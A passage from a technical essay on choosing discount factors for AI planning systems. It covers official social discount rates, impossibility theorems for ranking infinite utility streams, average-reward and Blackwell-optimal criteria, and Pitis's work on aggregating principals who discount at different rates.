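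| Economists' mean δ | Welfare | 1.1% | 0.989 | 33% |
| Economists' median overall rate | Consumption | 2% | 0.980 | 14% |
| Philosophers' median overall rate | Consumption | 2.4% | 0.977 | 9% |
| US, 2023 version | Consumption | 2% falling to 1.1% | 0.980 rising to 0.989 | 15% |
| US, 2003 version, lower rate | Consumption | 3% | 0.971 | 5% |
| US, 2003 version, higher rate | Consumption | 7% | 0.935 | 0.1% |
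| UK Green Book | Consumption | 3.5% falling to 2.5% | 0.966 rising to 0.976 | 5% |

The second column is the one to check before copying a number into an AI system. All the government rates are consumption discount rates, although their names suggest otherwise. OMB called its 2023 figure the "social rate of time preference", and the Treasury calls its rate the "Social Time Preference Rate". An engineer looking for an authoritative value of pure time preference could easily pick one of these by mistake.

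The official British discount rate of 3.5% a year already allows for later people being richer. Suppose the designers of a planning system use this rate to set γ to 1/1.035 a year, and define reward as the logarithm of people's consumption, a common measure of welfare. The system then discounts later people twice for being richer. With growth of 2% a year, the logarithm alone makes an extra unit of goods a century from now worth about a seventh as much as one today. The discount factor multiplies that by 0.032, leaving the unit with about 0.4% of the weight it would have today. This is equivalent to a consumption discount rate of 5.6% a year.

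Following the Treasury's reasoning correctly would mean removing the growth term and basing γ on 0.5% + 1%, or on 0.5% alone if the system's model of the world already includes catastrophic risks. At 1.5%, the extra unit of goods keeps about 3.1% of its weight, almost exactly the same as under a constant official rate of 3.5%.

The American rates can't be broken down this way. OMB derived its 2% rate from bond yields, and market returns alone can't determine δ, so designers who use welfare as an AI's reward have to choose δ themselves.

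### Learning agents in climate models

Nobody can test a century of climate policy by trial and error, so researchers who apply reinforcement learning to it train agents in simplified models of the climate and the economy.

In 2022, Tianyu Zhang and colleagues released RICE-N, a simulation of climate negotiations built on a regional model by Nordhaus. Each region is a learning agent that decides how much to save and how far to cut emissions, and its reward is its population's utility from consumption. A run has 20 steps of five years each. Since utility already reflects the falling value of extra consumption, γ in such a model plays the role of δ, and the yearly rate is γ^(−1/5) − 1.

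With five-year steps, a γ of 0.99 discounts by 0.2% a year, 0.95 by 1.0% and 0.9 by 2.1%. Designers would need a γ of about 0.975 to match the economists' median δ of 0.5%, and 0.996 to match the philosophers' 0.075%. Converting the 3% from Circular A-4 instead would give 0.863 and would count growth twice.

The length of the run also matters. A run of 20 five-year steps covers a century, and nothing after that counts unless the designers add a value for the state of the world at the end. Carbon dioxide released in the 19th step will keep warming the planet long after the 20th, but the agents lose almost nothing by releasing it.

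In 2019, Felix Strnad and colleagues instead trained an agent to keep a simulated world within environmental and social limits, such as a maximum level of atmospheric carbon and a minimum level of economic output. The agent's reward doesn't directly measure anyone's welfare, so γ can't be translated directly into δ.

In the simplest case, where the agent earns 1 for every year within the limits and 0 for every other year, the discount factor γ may not matter. If some policy stays within the limits for ever, it earns the maximum every year, so no other policy can beat it at any discount factor. The value of γ matters when every available policy eventually breaks a limit, because the agent then has to weigh an early breach against a late one. With yearly steps and γ = 0.99, it would accept a two-year breach a century from now to avoid a one-year breach today. The value also matters if the reward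 rises with the distance from the limits, since the agent can then accept a narrow margin later in exchange for a comfortable one now.

Changing the step length can also reverse a plan. Suppose a team trains the reservoir planner with yearly steps and γ = 0.99, then switches to five-year steps to save computing time without changing γ. The yearly discount rate falls from 1.0% to 0.2%, which is low enough to change the best plan, so the system shares the reservoir instead of draining it.

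## Is an objective with no discounting well defined?

If the designers of a planning system count later welfare in full and include the risk of extinction in the system's model of the world, they have no ethical reason to set γ below 1. Setting γ = 1 works if the plan has a fixed end date, but without one the total is usually infinite and can't be used to rank plans.

An alternative to adding up welfare is to ask what conditions a fair ranking of endless futures would have to satisfy. We can write a future as a stream (u₁, u₂, u₃, …), where uₜ is the welfare of generation t. One condition is anonymity, the exchange test from the reservoir example. Another is strong Pareto, which requires that a stream rank higher if it is better for some generation and worse for none. With finitely many generations, ranking streams by total welfare satisfies both.

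### The impossibility theorems

With infinitely many generations, the two conditions are very hard to combine. *The limit of discounted utilitarianism* (Jonsson and Voorneveld, 2018) traces the main results. In 1965 the economist Peter Diamond proved that no complete and continuous ranking satisfies both. In any complete ranking that does, arbitrarily small changes in welfare can overturn some strict preferences. Kaushik Basu and Tapan Mitra proved in 2003 that, even without continuity, no numerical welfare function satisfies both. Such a function gives each stream a single number, with higher numbers for better streams. Reinforcement learning normally uses objectives of this form.

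To prove this, let each generation's welfare be 0 or 1, list all the fractions between 0 and 1, and pair the nth fraction with the nth generation. For every real number p between 0 and 1, let x(p) be the stream in which a generation gets 1 if its fraction is below p and 0 otherwise. Let y(p) be the same stream with one more generation raised from 0 to 1. Strong Pareto requires y(p) to be assigned a higher number than x(p), so there is a gap between the two numbers.

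If q is larger than p, infinitely many fractions lie between them, so x(q) gives 1 to infinitely many generations that get 0 in x(p). By anonymity, moving the extra 1 in y(p) to one of those generations doesn't change the number. Compared with the rearranged y(p), x(q) is better for some generations and worse for none, so its number is higher. The gap for q therefore lies above the gap for p, which means that the gaps for different real numbers never overlap. But each gap contains a fraction, and there are more real numbers than fractions, so this is impossible.

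A ranking can state which of two streams is better without assigning numbers to them. Lars-Gunnar Svensson proved in 1980 that a complete ranking of this kind exists and satisfies both conditions. But the proof uses the axiom of choice, which lets mathematicians assume infinitely many selections without giving a rule for making them. Zame proved in *Can intergenerational equity be operationalized?* (2007) that the weaker axioms behind almost all of formal economics and classical analysis can't establish that such a ranking exists. Even with the axiom of choice, nobody can explicitly define a ranking and prove that it has the required properties. Luc Lauwers reached a similar result by a different method.

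A computer program is an explicit definition, so this rules out any program that can be proved to rank every pair of endless streams and satisfy both conditions.

Zame also claimed, wrongly, that a fair ranking must leave almost all pairs of streams tied or unranked. Greinecker and Nielsen (2025) proved in *Strict Comparisons of Infinite Utility Streams* that some complete rankings satisfy both conditions and have almost no ties. The error doesn't affect Zame's other theorems. The new rankings depend on the axiom of choice too, so nobody can write one down.

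These theorems cover every conceivable stream, but a planner only has to compare the streams its own actions can produce, and a usable rule may exist for those.

### Four substitutes for the total

The usual substitutes compare two streams u and v directly. Let D(T) = (u₁ − v₁) + … + (u_T − v_T) be u's total lead over v after T generations. In the table, "lim inf" means the lowest level to which a quantity keeps returning in the long run. If the quantity converges, this is its limit.

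The last column applies each rule to an example from *An Axiomatic Approach to Markov Decision Problems* (Jonsson, 2017). Suppose a region's harvests alternate between 2 and 0. The planner can start the cycle now, which gives u = (2, 0, 2, 0, …), or take a one-off benefit c and start the cycle a generation later, which gives v = (c, 2, 0, 2, …).

| Criterion | u is at least as good as v if | Result in the example |
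|---|---|---|
| Average reward | lim inf D(T)/T ≥ 0 | A tie, whatever c is |
| Overtaking | lim inf D(T) ≥ 0 | No ranking if c is between 0 and 2 |
| Average overtaking | lim inf [D(1) + … + D(T)]/T ≥ 0 | u if c is below 1, v if c is above 1 |
| Limit of discounted sums | lim inf of Σ γ^(t−1)(uₜ − vₜ) ≥ 0 as γ approaches 1 | u if c is below 1, v if c is above 1 |

After an odd number of generations u is ahead by 2 − c, and after an even number it is behind by c. If c is between 0 and 2, the lead alternates forever, so neither stream overtakes the other. Jonsson mentions a looser definition, common in studies of economic growth, under which a plan is optimal if no other plan overtakes it. Both plans are then optimal, so this definition doesn't help anyone choose between them. In *On the Impossibility of Representing Infinite Utility Streams*, Crespo, Núñez and Rincón-Zapatero (2007) extended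 Basu and Mitra's result to prove that overtaking can't be turned into a numerical objective either.

The average-reward criterion always gives an answer here, but a poor one. Both streams average 1 per generation, so they tie even if c is a million. Averaging over infinitely many generations erases any benefit or harm to a finite number of them, which violates strong Pareto. If civilisation is certain to end at some point, every plan has a long-run average of zero, so the safety programme that extended the expected future from 500 years to 1,000 would tie with doing nothing.

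Average overtaking takes the mean of the lead over time. In the example the lead is 2 − c half the time and −c the other half, so the mean is 1 − c. The limit of discounted sums gives the same answer, because the discounted difference is

(2 − c) − 2γ + 2γ² − 2γ³ + … = 2/(1 + γ) − c,

which approaches 1 − c as γ approaches 1.

Jonsson and Voorneveld give a reason, apart from this arithmetic, for the dividing line to be at c = 1. Suppose that for some c, the delayed stream (c, 2, 0, 2, …) is exactly as good as (2, 0, 2, 0, …). Then a second delay on the same terms, which gives (c, c, 2, 0, 2, 0, …), should be equally good too. This stream matches the original from the third generation on, so the two can be equally good only if c + c = 2 + 0, which means c = 1. More generally, the right compensation for delaying a repeating stream by one generation is the stream's average welfare.

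The same reasoning limits how fair a criterion can be. With c = 0, both criteria rank (2, 0, 2, 0, …) above (0, 2, 0, 2, …). Some economists object that this favours earlier people, because swapping generation 1 with 2, 3 with 4, and so on turns one stream into the other. But if the two streams were equally good, then by stationarity, one of Koopmans's conditions, they would still be equally good with a 0 added at the start of each. Then (0, 0, 2, 0, 2, …) would be as good as (0, 2, 0, 2, …), and therefore as good as (2, 0, 2, 0, 2, …), although it is worse for the first generation and better for nobody. To avoid this, we must limit anonymity to finitely many swaps or give up either strong Pareto or stationarity.

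### Gain, bias and Blackwell optimality

In a decision process with finitely many states and actions, these comparisons come down to two numbers for each policy. Dewanto and Gallagher describe an expansion that Blackwell introduced in 1962. If a policy is stationary, meaning that its choice depends only on the current state and not on the date, its discounted value is

V = g/(1 − γ) + b + e,

where e shrinks to zero as γ approaches 1. The gain g is the average reward per step. The bias b measures how much better or worse the early steps are than that average. In the harvest example both plans have a gain of 1. The bias is 0.5 for starting now and c − 0.5 for waiting, and the difference is again 1 − c.

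A planner can therefore compare gains first and use bias to break ties, much as a dictionary orders words by their first letter and then by later ones. In general, no single number can reproduce such an order, which is consistent with Basu and Mitra's theorem. Blackwell called a policy nearly optimal if it comes first in this ordering. The criterion is stronger than that term sounds, since it is the same as the limit of discounted sums.

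Blackwell optimality is stricter than average-reward optimality because it requires one policy to be best for every γ from some critical value up to 1. Arthur Veinott later defined a series of increasingly selective criteria, from average reward through near-optimality to Blackwell optimality.

The stricter criterion, Blackwell optimality, is no improvement for a planner that serves several generations, because it favors earlier people. If c = 1, near-optimality treats the two harvest plans as equal. But for every γ below 1, the discounted value of starting now is higher by (1 − γ)/(1 + γ), so starting now is the only Blackwell-optimal choice. Blackwell optimality likewise ranks one unit of welfare for the first generation above one unit for the second. This preference only breaks ties, but it violates anonymity, so near-optimality is the better criterion for designers who want strict equality.

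### Jonsson's theorem

Jonsson proved that, for finite decision processes, average overtaking is essentially the only ranking that satisfies strong Pareto, anonymity, stationarity and two further conditions. The first links endless streams to finite ones. If, for every sufficiently large n, u is better than v when both are cut off after n generations, then u is at least as good as v. The second is additivity, which requires that adding the same stream to both u and v leave their ranking unchanged.

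If a ranking satisfies all five conditions, any policy that it ranks best among stationary policies is also best among them under average overtaking. If the ranking is also continuous in a mild sense and can compare every pair of streams that stationary policies generate, it agrees with average overtaking on all of those pairs. In finite processes, the same policies are best under average overtaking and under the limit of discounted sums, and Blackwell had already shown that a stationary policy of this kind always exists.

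The proof relies on the fact that a stationary policy in a finite process produces a stream that settles into a repeating cycle, apart from deviations that fade quickly enough to have a finite sum. If two streams have different averages, the five conditions put the one with the higher average first. If the averages are equal, the lead D(1), D(2), D(3), … also settles into a cycle. The difference between u and v is this sequence of leads minus the same sequence delayed by one generation:

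u − v = (D(1), D(2), D(3), …) − (0, D(1), D(2), …).

Additivity implies that u is at least as good as v exactly when delaying the sequence of leads without compensation does not improve it. By the argument about compensation, this depends on whether the average lead is at least zero, which is the test for average overtaking.

Suppose a designer's model records the water in a reservoir to the nearest per cent, and the population and the state of the economy in a limited number of bands. The designer can then define an undiscounted objective precisely, treat all generations equally, and be sure that a best stationary policy exists. Streams that can't be ranked don't arise in such a model. To find a pair that the limit of discounted sums can't rank, Jonsson and Voorneveld had to build a stream with runs of zeros and ones whose lengths grow like factorials.

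Additivity is open to dispute, however. Together with anonymity, it implies that giving two generations 10 and 2 is exactly as good as giving them 6 each. Adding 4 to the second generation in both cases turns the pairs into 10 and 6, and 6 and 10, which differ only by a swap. Anyone who thinks welfare matters more when it goes to the worse-off will reject additivity.

The objective is well defined, but comparing gain before bias brings back Arrow's worry about unreasonable sacrifice. A permanent rise of 0.001 per generation outweighs a one-time loss of a million units, even though the rise takes a billion generations to make up for the loss.

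*Big Advance in Infinite Ethics*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, suggests that processes with finitely many states may be all that a decision-maker needs in practice, because a brain with finitely many neurons can be in only finitely many states. It also points out that the reward for each state has to stay the same for ever, which is a weakness because we might revise our values after learning, for instance, that insects are more conscious than we thought. Designers could try to include the planner's beliefs in the state, but beliefs vary continuously, so the number of states would generally become infinite.

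### What finite models hide

The economist David Gale studied the best-known failure in 1967, in work on optimal growth. A society must divide a fixed stock of some resource, usually described as a cake, among infinitely many generations. Suppose the stock is 100 units and a generation that consumes c units has welfare √c. If n generations share the stock equally, total welfare is n × √(100/n) = 10√n. The total is 10 if one generation consumes everything, 100 if a hundred generations share the stock, and 1,000 if ten thousand do.

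No plan is best. If two generations get different amounts, evening them out raises total welfare, so a best plan would have to give every generation the same amount. But any equal share above zero would require more than the whole stock, and giving every generation nothing is the worst plan.

A best plan exists with discounting, but we can't use it to work out what to do without discounting. With a discount factor γ, the best plan gives the first generation a fraction 1 − γ² of the stock and each later generation γ² times as much as the one before. The first generation gets about 2% of the stock at γ = 0.99 and 0.2% at γ = 0.999. As γ approaches 1, every generation's share approaches zero, so the best discounted plans approach a plan that gives every generation nothing, which is the worst plan without discounting.

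Jonsson's theorem doesn't apply directly, because the remaining stock can take infinitely many values. An engineer would probably round the stock, which makes the process finite. If the stock is rounded to whole units, the best plan gives 1 unit to each of 100 generations. If it is rounded to hundredths of a unit, the best plan gives 0.01 units to each of 10,000 generations. Both models have a well-defined optimum, but the optimum depends on the rounding and not on any fact about the resource or the people.

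This result depends mainly on the assumption that even a tiny share makes a life worth something. If the objective includes a threshold for a worthwhile life, as in Nakano and Nishimura's model of a dynasty, a best plan exists again, but the number of generations then depends on where designers set the threshold.

An undiscounted objective can also fail when a planner always gains by waiting. Suppose a fund grows by 1 unit a year, and a planner can spend it only once, on the people alive at the time. Each unit produces one unit of welfare. Without discounting, waiting another year is always better than spending now, but waiting for ever is worst, because nobody gets anything. At γ = 0.99 a year, the best time to spend is after about 100 years, and at γ = 0.999, after about 1,000. The best time gets later without limit as γ approaches 1, so no policy is Blackwell optimal.

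Accepting a nearly optimal plan can help only if the payoff has an upper limit. If spending after t years produces t/(t + 1) units, the planner can spend after 99 years and get 99% of the upper limit. If the fund grows without limit, spending at any date produces a negligible fraction of what spending at a much later date would.

Even in a finite process, an undiscounted agent can put off spending forever. Suppose the fund stays at 1 unit and the agent may spend it in any year. Spending it now is worth 1, and so is waiting, if the agent spends it later. An agent that chooses again each year and always breaks the tie by waiting will never spend anything. Comparing complete policies avoids this problem, because "always wait" is worth 0 and "spend now" is worth 1. A discount factor slightly below 1 also avoids it, which is one practical argument for the tie-breaker in Blackwell optimality.

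### How γ can drop out of the objective

Reinforcement learning researchers arrived at the undiscounted objective differently, through an interest in tasks that continue indefinitely, such as controlling the temperature of a data centre. In *Discounted Reinforcement Learning Is Not an Optimization Problem*, Naik, Shariff and colleagues (2019) argue that discounting suits such tasks poorly and recommend maximising average reward instead.

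Part of their argument is a result that also appears in the standard textbook by Richard Sutton and Andrew Barto. Fix a policy, and let d(s) be the share of time the agent spends in state s in the long run. If V is the policy's discounted value and r its reward in each state, then

V(s) = r(s) + γ Σ P(s′ | s) V(s′).

Now average both sides over the long-run states, using d as the weights. The left side becomes the average discounted value, A. The average of r is the gain, g. If today's state comes from the long-run distribution, so does tomorrow's, and the last term is therefore γA. So

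A = g + γA, and A = g/(1 − γ).

A policy's average discounted value is its average reward multiplied by 1/(1 − γ), which is the same for every policy. Ranking policies by average discounted value therefore gives the same order as ranking them by average reward, for any γ below 1.

In the bus-engine problem, a manager who always replaces worn engines has a low-mileage engine two-thirds of the time, which gives a gain of (2/3) × 1 − (1/3) × 0.5 = 0.5. Without replacement, the engine ends up permanently worn and the gain is 0.2. At γ = 0.5, the average discounted values are 1.0 and 0.4, so always replacing ranks higher. Yet a manager with the same γ who has a worn engine today will keep it, because from that state keeping it is worth 0.4 and always replacing is worth only 0.2.

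The difference is in which states are counted. The manager judges each policy from the present state, as ordinary learning algorithms do, so γ affects the choice. The average also counts all the later periods in which the manager has a good engine because of a replacement policy. Naik and colleagues warn that an algorithm that maximises discounted value does not necessarily maximise average reward.

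They dismiss judging a policy from its starting state because a long-lived agent may never return there. That is reasonable for a data centre, but much less so for a planner whose reward is people's welfare, because the starting state is the world today and the generations between now and the long run are people too. Average reward would give no weight to a thousand miserable generations on the way to a given steady state, whereas near-optimality counts them through the bias.

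### Why not simply raise γ?

In principle, a designer can avoid these problems in a finite process by setting γ to 0.9999 and using a standard algorithm, because every γ above the critical value gives an optimal undiscounted policy. Naik and colleagues give two reasons why this often fails in practice.

First, the critical value depends on how long actions take to have consequences, which designers don't know in advance. In their example, an agent repeatedly chooses between a reward of 1 on the first step and a reward of 2 on the fifth. If both routes take equally long, the agent waits only if 2γ⁴ exceeds 1, so γ must be above 0.84. If the larger reward came on the 50th step, γ would have to exceed 0.986, and on the 500th, 0.9986.

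Second, many algorithms that learn discounted values become unstable as γ approaches 1. Kazemi, Perez and colleagues (2025), in *Average Reward Reinforcement Learning for Omega-Regular and Mean-Payoff Objectives*, add that a neural network may lack the resolution to distinguish good actions from bad ones over long horizons. In the harvest example with c = 0.9 and γ = 0.9999, the two plans are worth about 10,000.5 and 10,000.4, so an error of 0.1% in either estimate is a hundred times as large as the difference between them.

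Naik and colleagues think there is a more fundamental problem than instability. The usual definition calls a policy optimal if no other policy has a higher discounted value in any state. Such a policy exists when an agent can represent every possible policy. Large systems, however, use function approximation, in which a network with a limited number of parameters replaces a complete table of states. Suppose such a system can't distinguish wet years from dry ones, so it must use one rule for both. Releasing a lot of water is better starting from a wet year, but releasing little is better starting from a dry one. Neither rule is better in every state, so the definition doesn't identify an optimal one.

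Designers have to decide how much weight each state gets. If they weight states by long-run frequency, γ drops out and the objective becomes average reward. It also becomes average reward if they let γ approach 1, with the usual scaling by 1 − γ. For a fixed γ, they could use the starting state. Naik and colleagues reject this option, but it makes sense for a planner that begins with the present generation, so the claim that discounting is "not an optimization problem" is too strong for that case.

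### Recent work on averages

Kazemi and colleagues extend average-reward learning to requirements about endless behaviour, such as visiting a certain place again and again. They translate each requirement into an average-reward objective, and their agent learns in a single run without being reset. It can also maximise an ordinary average reward among the policies most likely to meet the requirement. In tests, the method reliably found optimal policies, including where earlier approaches failed.

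Methods of this kind usually need a "communicating" process, in which the agent can get from any state to any other under some policy. Kazemi and colleagues relax this to allow some states that the agent leaves for good. But for a long-term planner, the most important mistakes are often irreversible, such as draining an aquifer that doesn't refill or causing an extinction, and an agent that learns by trial and error can't recover from them.

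No finite stretch of behaviour can violate their requirements, which would be worrying in social planning. A rule that every region must receive water infinitely often would still hold if one region first went without it for ten thousand years.

Nakamura (2026), in *The Cesàro average criterion on infinite utility streams and its extensions*, defends the long-run average on ethical grounds. Economists call this the Cesàro average, the limit of the average over the first T generations. It gives a complete, continuous, numerical ranking of all bounded streams that have such an average, and it satisfies anonymity. Nakamura avoids the impossibility theorems by weakening strong Pareto to a condition that applies only if every generation gains at least some fixed amount, however small.

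Under one especially simple set of four conditions, any complete ranking of these streams must be by their long-run average. The first two conditions are the weaker Pareto condition and continuity. The third is that it doesn't matter which generation receives an extra unit of welfare. The fourth is that the ranking of two streams follows from how they compare when we replace everything after generation T in each stream with that stream's average up to T, for all large T.

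The change to strong Pareto is drastic for a planner, although Nakamura describes it as slight. Under the criterion, better lives for the next million generations have no value if later generations are unaffected. Nor do gains of 1/t for every generation t, because the average gain approaches zero as more generations are counted. Most decisions that governments or AI systems face probably affect a finite number of generations, and the criterion can't guide any of those decisions.

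Some streams don't have a long-run average. If good and bad generations alternate in runs of 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on, the share of good generations so far keeps swinging between about two-thirds and one-third. Nakamura extends the ranking to such streams, but the conditions no longer determine a unique answer. Even with full additivity, they give only upper and lower bounds on a stream's value.

### Does it matter if the future is finite?

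Humanity won't last forever, which is a good reply to the impossibility theorems. With a known last generation, the undiscounted sum is finite and satisfies anonymity and strong Pareto, and the theorems don't apply. But nobody knows the end date, and some objectives are extremely sensitive to it.

In the harvest example with c between 0 and 2, starting now is better if the world lasts an odd number of generations, and waiting is better if it lasts an even number. A sensible planner wouldn't base a decision on whether the number is odd or even. If every end date from 1 to T is equally likely, the expected lead of the first plan is [D(1) + … + D(T)]/T, the quantity used in average overtaking. If the world instead has a constant chance of 1 − γ of ending after each generation, the expected lead is the discounted sum, and taking the limit as γ approaches 1 means letting that chance shrink towards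 zero. So both criteria can also be read as rules for a very long but finite future of unknown length.

They don't remove all the uncertainty. The expected number of future people can be infinite even if extinction is certain to happen eventually, as in the earlier example with an unknown hazard rate.

A version of the cake problem also remains when the number of generations is finite. A best plan then exists for every end date, but it is of little use if the planner has the date wrong. If exactly 100 generations will live, the best plan gives each of them 1 unit, and total welfare is 100. A planner that expects 10,000 generations gives each 0.01 units. If only 100 then exist, total welfare is 10, and 99 of the 100 units are wasted.

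Before relying on an undiscounted objective, designers can compute the best plan for several distant end dates and check whether its early steps change. In the bus-engine problem, an undiscounted manager replaces a worn engine whenever at least two periods remain, whether the company closes after ten periods or ten thousand. In the cake problem, the first generation's share halves each time the number of generations doubles, so the planner can't decide how much people should eat today without estimating how long humanity will last.

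## Whose time preference should an AI that serves many people follow?

An undiscounted objective treats every generation alike, but the people an AI system serves may not want that. In the 2014 survey of economists, answers for pure time preference ranged from 0 to 8% a year, and the public probably disagrees at least as much. A system that acts for many people could calculate each person's discounted total for every plan and choose the plan with the highest sum across people. *Consistent Aggregation of Objectives with Diverse Time Preferences Requires Non-Markovian Rewards* (Pitis, 2023) shows that this method can lead to the worst available plan.

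### The agent that never works

Pitis's example concerns one agent with two objectives, work and play, though they could also be the wishes of two principals. Each day the agent does one or the other. A day of play earns a reward of 0.5. Its discount factor is γ = 0.5, because tomorrow's fun matters much less than today's. A day of work earns 0.3, with γ = 0.9, because its benefits come later and a day's delay makes little difference. The value of a plan is the sum of the two discounted totals.

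| Plan | Calculation | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Always play | 0.5/(1 − 0.5) | 1.00 |
| Always work | 0.3/(1 − 0.9) | 3.00 |
| Play once, then always work | 0.5 + 0.9 × 3 | 3.20 |
| Play twice, then always work | 0.5 + 0.25 + 0.81 × 3 | 3.18 |

The best plan is to play today and work from tomorrow on. Viewed from today, playing tomorrow is worth 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25, and working tomorrow is worth 0.9 × 0.3 = 0.27. But when tomorrow comes, the agent recalculates, and playing that day is worth 0.5, against 0.3 for working. So it plays again and plans to start work the day after. This repeats, so the agent plays every day, which is the plan worth 1.00.

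Each objective has a constant discount factor and would never cause a reversal on its own, but adding them together does. In 1955, the economist Robert Strotz analysed broken plans of this kind and described two remedies. People can bind themselves in advance, or choose the best plan among those they will actually carry out. Only binding helps here, because play adds 0.5 today and work adds 0.3, whatever the agent does tomorrow. An agent that correctly predicts its own procrastination therefore still plays.

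### Why one discount factor can't serve everyone

Suppose a household robot serves Alice and Bob and must combine their preferences into a single ranking of plans. Pitis sets out conditions that a method for doing this should meet, and proves that no method meets them all, because Alice and Bob may have different discount factors. Alice, Bob and the robot must all rank plans by expected utility and be dynamically consistent. If Alice and Bob are both indifferent between two plans, the robot must be too, which economists call Pareto indifference. The method must work whatever preferences Alice and Bob have, and both of them must be able to affect the result.

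The proof starts from a theorem that Harsanyi published in 1955. If everyone maximises expected utility and the robot respects shared indifference, the robot's value for a plan must be a weighted sum of theirs (plus a constant, which makes no difference):

V = w_A V_A + w_B V_B.

Suppose Alice finds two plans starting tomorrow equally good, but Bob doesn't. Let D be the difference in their value to Bob, measured tomorrow. We can calculate the difference for the robot today in two ways. If we discount D to today and then apply Bob's weight, we get w_B × γ_B × D. If we apply his weight first, we get the robot's difference tomorrow, and discounting that by the robot's own factor γ gives γ × w_B × D. The two results must be equal, so γ = γ_B. The same argument with two plans that differ in value only to Alice gives γ = γ_A. Both can be true only if Alice and Bob discount at the same rate, in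 which case the weighted sum works.

### Groups that discount less and less

Economists had found the same difficulty in household and public decisions. Jackson and Yariv (2011), in *Collective Dynamic Choice*, imagine a couple, Constantine and Patience, with daily discount factors of 0.5 and 0.8, who share whatever they receive and add up their utilities. Offered 10 units today or 15 tomorrow, they value the first at 10 + 10 = 20 and the second at 7.5 + 12 = 19.5, so they take the 10. If both dates are a day later, the totals are 13 and 13.35, so they prefer to wait for the 15, but they will change their minds when the first date arrives.

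Patience and Constantine's joint discount factor is 0.65 for the first day of delay and about 0.68 for the second, and it approaches 0.8 as the delay grows. At long delays, almost all the remaining weight comes from Patience, because Constantine has discounted the outcome to nearly nothing. In *Social Discounting and the Long Rate of Interest*, Brody and Hughston (2018) give the general result, which they credit to Weitzman. If a finite number of people each discount at a constant rate, the rate implied by averaging their discount factors falls towards the lowest rate in the group as the delay grows. The American discount rate of 2023 declined with longer delays for the same mathematical reason, although OMB averaged over possible interest rates instead of people.

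If individual rates follow an exponential distribution, the group discounts hyperbolically, by the same formula as a planner with an unknown hazard rate. With a mean of 2% a year, the group's rate is 2% at first, 1% after 50 years and 0.4% after 200. So a group of people who are each consistent over time will break its own plans, as the gym member did, if it restarts the curve at every decision. Adding up utilities produces this pattern, and *Decreasing impatience* (Chambers, Echenique and Miller, 2021) also derives it from a method of combining discount factors modelled on parimutuel betting.

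Voting doesn't settle the matter either. Jackson and Yariv prove that majority votes can cycle, with plan A beating B, B beating C, and C beating A, so the person with the middle discount factor does not decide every vote. In the following example, three voters choose among three plans that each deliver welfare over three periods.

| Plan | Value at γ = 0.2 | Value at γ = 0.5 | Value at γ = 0.9 |
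|---|---|---|---|
| A: 30, 60, 0 | 42.0 | 60.0 | 84.0 |
| B: 15, 85, 0 | 32.0 | 57.5 | 91.5 |
| C: 40, 0, 60 | 42.4 | 55.0 | 88.6 |

Two of the three voters prefer A to B, two prefer B to C, and two prefer C to A. The middle voter's favourite, A, loses to C because the least and most patient voters both prefer C.

### Letting the weights shrink

Pitis's solution is to let the weights change over time. After each step, the agent multiplies each principal's weight by that principal's own discount factor. In the work-and-play example, both weights start at 1. After the first day, play has a weight of 0.5 and work a weight of 0.9. Another day of play is then worth 0.25 and a day of work 0.27, the same values the agent gave them the day before, so it works. The weight on work relative to play keeps growing by a factor of 1.8 a day, so the agent keeps working.

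The reward for an action now depends on the past as well as the present state, so Pitis calls it non-Markovian. A day of play brings less reward on the second day than on the first, although nothing in the world has changed. The agent can still use standard algorithms without remembering its whole history if it stores one extra number for each principal, the running product of that person's discount factors, and treats those numbers as part of the state.

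Millner and Heal (2018) derived the same weights five years earlier in *Time consistency and time invariance in collective intertemporal choice*. They separate consistency from time invariance, which requires a group to rank possible futures the same way whenever it decides. A person with a constant discount factor satisfies both. Millner and Heal prove that a planner who adds up the utilities of people with different discount factors can satisfy either one, but not both. Jackson and Yariv took time invariance for granted, and therefore concluded that fair group decisions must be inconsistent.

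The same confusion affects the experimental evidence. Jackson and Yariv asked people in a laboratory to choose on behalf of groups whose members had different discount factors. Three-quarters of the subjects favoured the present in the way Constantine and Patience do, and fewer than 2% were time-consistent by Jackson and Yariv's definition. Commenting on the version published in 2014, Millner and Heal object that the subjects made one-off choices at a single date. Nobody checked later whether the subjects would abandon a plan.

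To ask whether it is fair that impatient people lose influence, Millner and Heal imagine 60-year-old twins, Ada and Bertha, who inherit a fortune that a planner divides equally. Ada is impatient and Bertha isn't. Suppose that each gets $100,000, that money earns no interest, that welfare is the logarithm of spending, and that their yearly discount factors are 0.9 and 0.98. Ada then spends a tenth of what she has left each year and Bertha a fiftieth. After ten years, Ada has about $35,000 and Bertha about $82,000. A time-invariant planner would divide the money equally again, taking about $23,000 from Bertha. A consistent planner would not redistribute it, because Ada's weight has fallen in the same proportion as her savings. Millner and Heal think most people would agree with the consistent planner, since Ada has already enjoyed her share.

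This defence is much weaker if the principals are groups that last for generations. Suppose half of a country discounts welfare at 1% a year and the other half at 3%, and each half passes its attitude on to its children. If the two halves start with equal influence, the patient half has 64% of the weight after 30 years, 88% after 100 years and 98% after 200 years. Someone born into the impatient half in year 200 then counts for about a fiftieth as much as someone born into the patient half that year, although they never benefited from their ancestors' early spending.

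When a planner doesn't know the hazard rate, weight shifts towards low rates in the same way that it shifts towards patient people when an AI combines many people's preferences. But survival is evidence that the hazard rate is low, while the passage of time isn't evidence that patient people were right.

Patient people also gain influence too late for irreversible decisions. If half the initial weight belongs to people who discount at 0.1% a year and half to people who discount at 3%, the reservoir planner described earlier scores draining at 15.3 and sharing at 13.6, so it drains the reservoir. The patient group would need about 86% of the initial weight to prevent this. Its weight would reach 85% by the time the third generation arrived, after the reservoir had been drained.

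### The first period as dictator

Shrinking weights keep an agent on its original plan, which is a drawback if people in the future want something else, because their wishes can't change the plan. Pitis cites a 1978 result by John Ferejohn and Talbot Page that dynamic consistency and some mild conditions make the first period a dictator over all the others.

Designers could try to include every generation's preferences in the sum from the start. But if the future is endless, the generations' weights must have a finite total, so a limited number of early generations hold almost all the weight. If each generation had 10% less weight than the one before, the first 44 would hold 99%. Pitis considers this not much better than rule by the first period alone. Judging policies by their long-run average removes the discount altogether, but in the work-and-play example it selects "always work", worth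 3.00, even though playing once first would be worth 3.20 to the first decision-maker and would leave later ones no worse off.

Another possibility is to let each decision-maker bind the agent for a limited time. Because of discounting, the first one needs to bind it for only a few dozen steps. Playing once and working for 30 steps is already worth 3.09, whatever happens afterwards. If the agent then resets its weights, the next decision-maker can bind it in the same way, so the agent plays once in every such period.

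Pitis prefers a smoother version, historical discounting, in which old preferences fade gradually. At each step the system changes a principal's weight to

ρ × (old weight × γᵢ/γ) + (1 − ρ) × (weight under current preferences),

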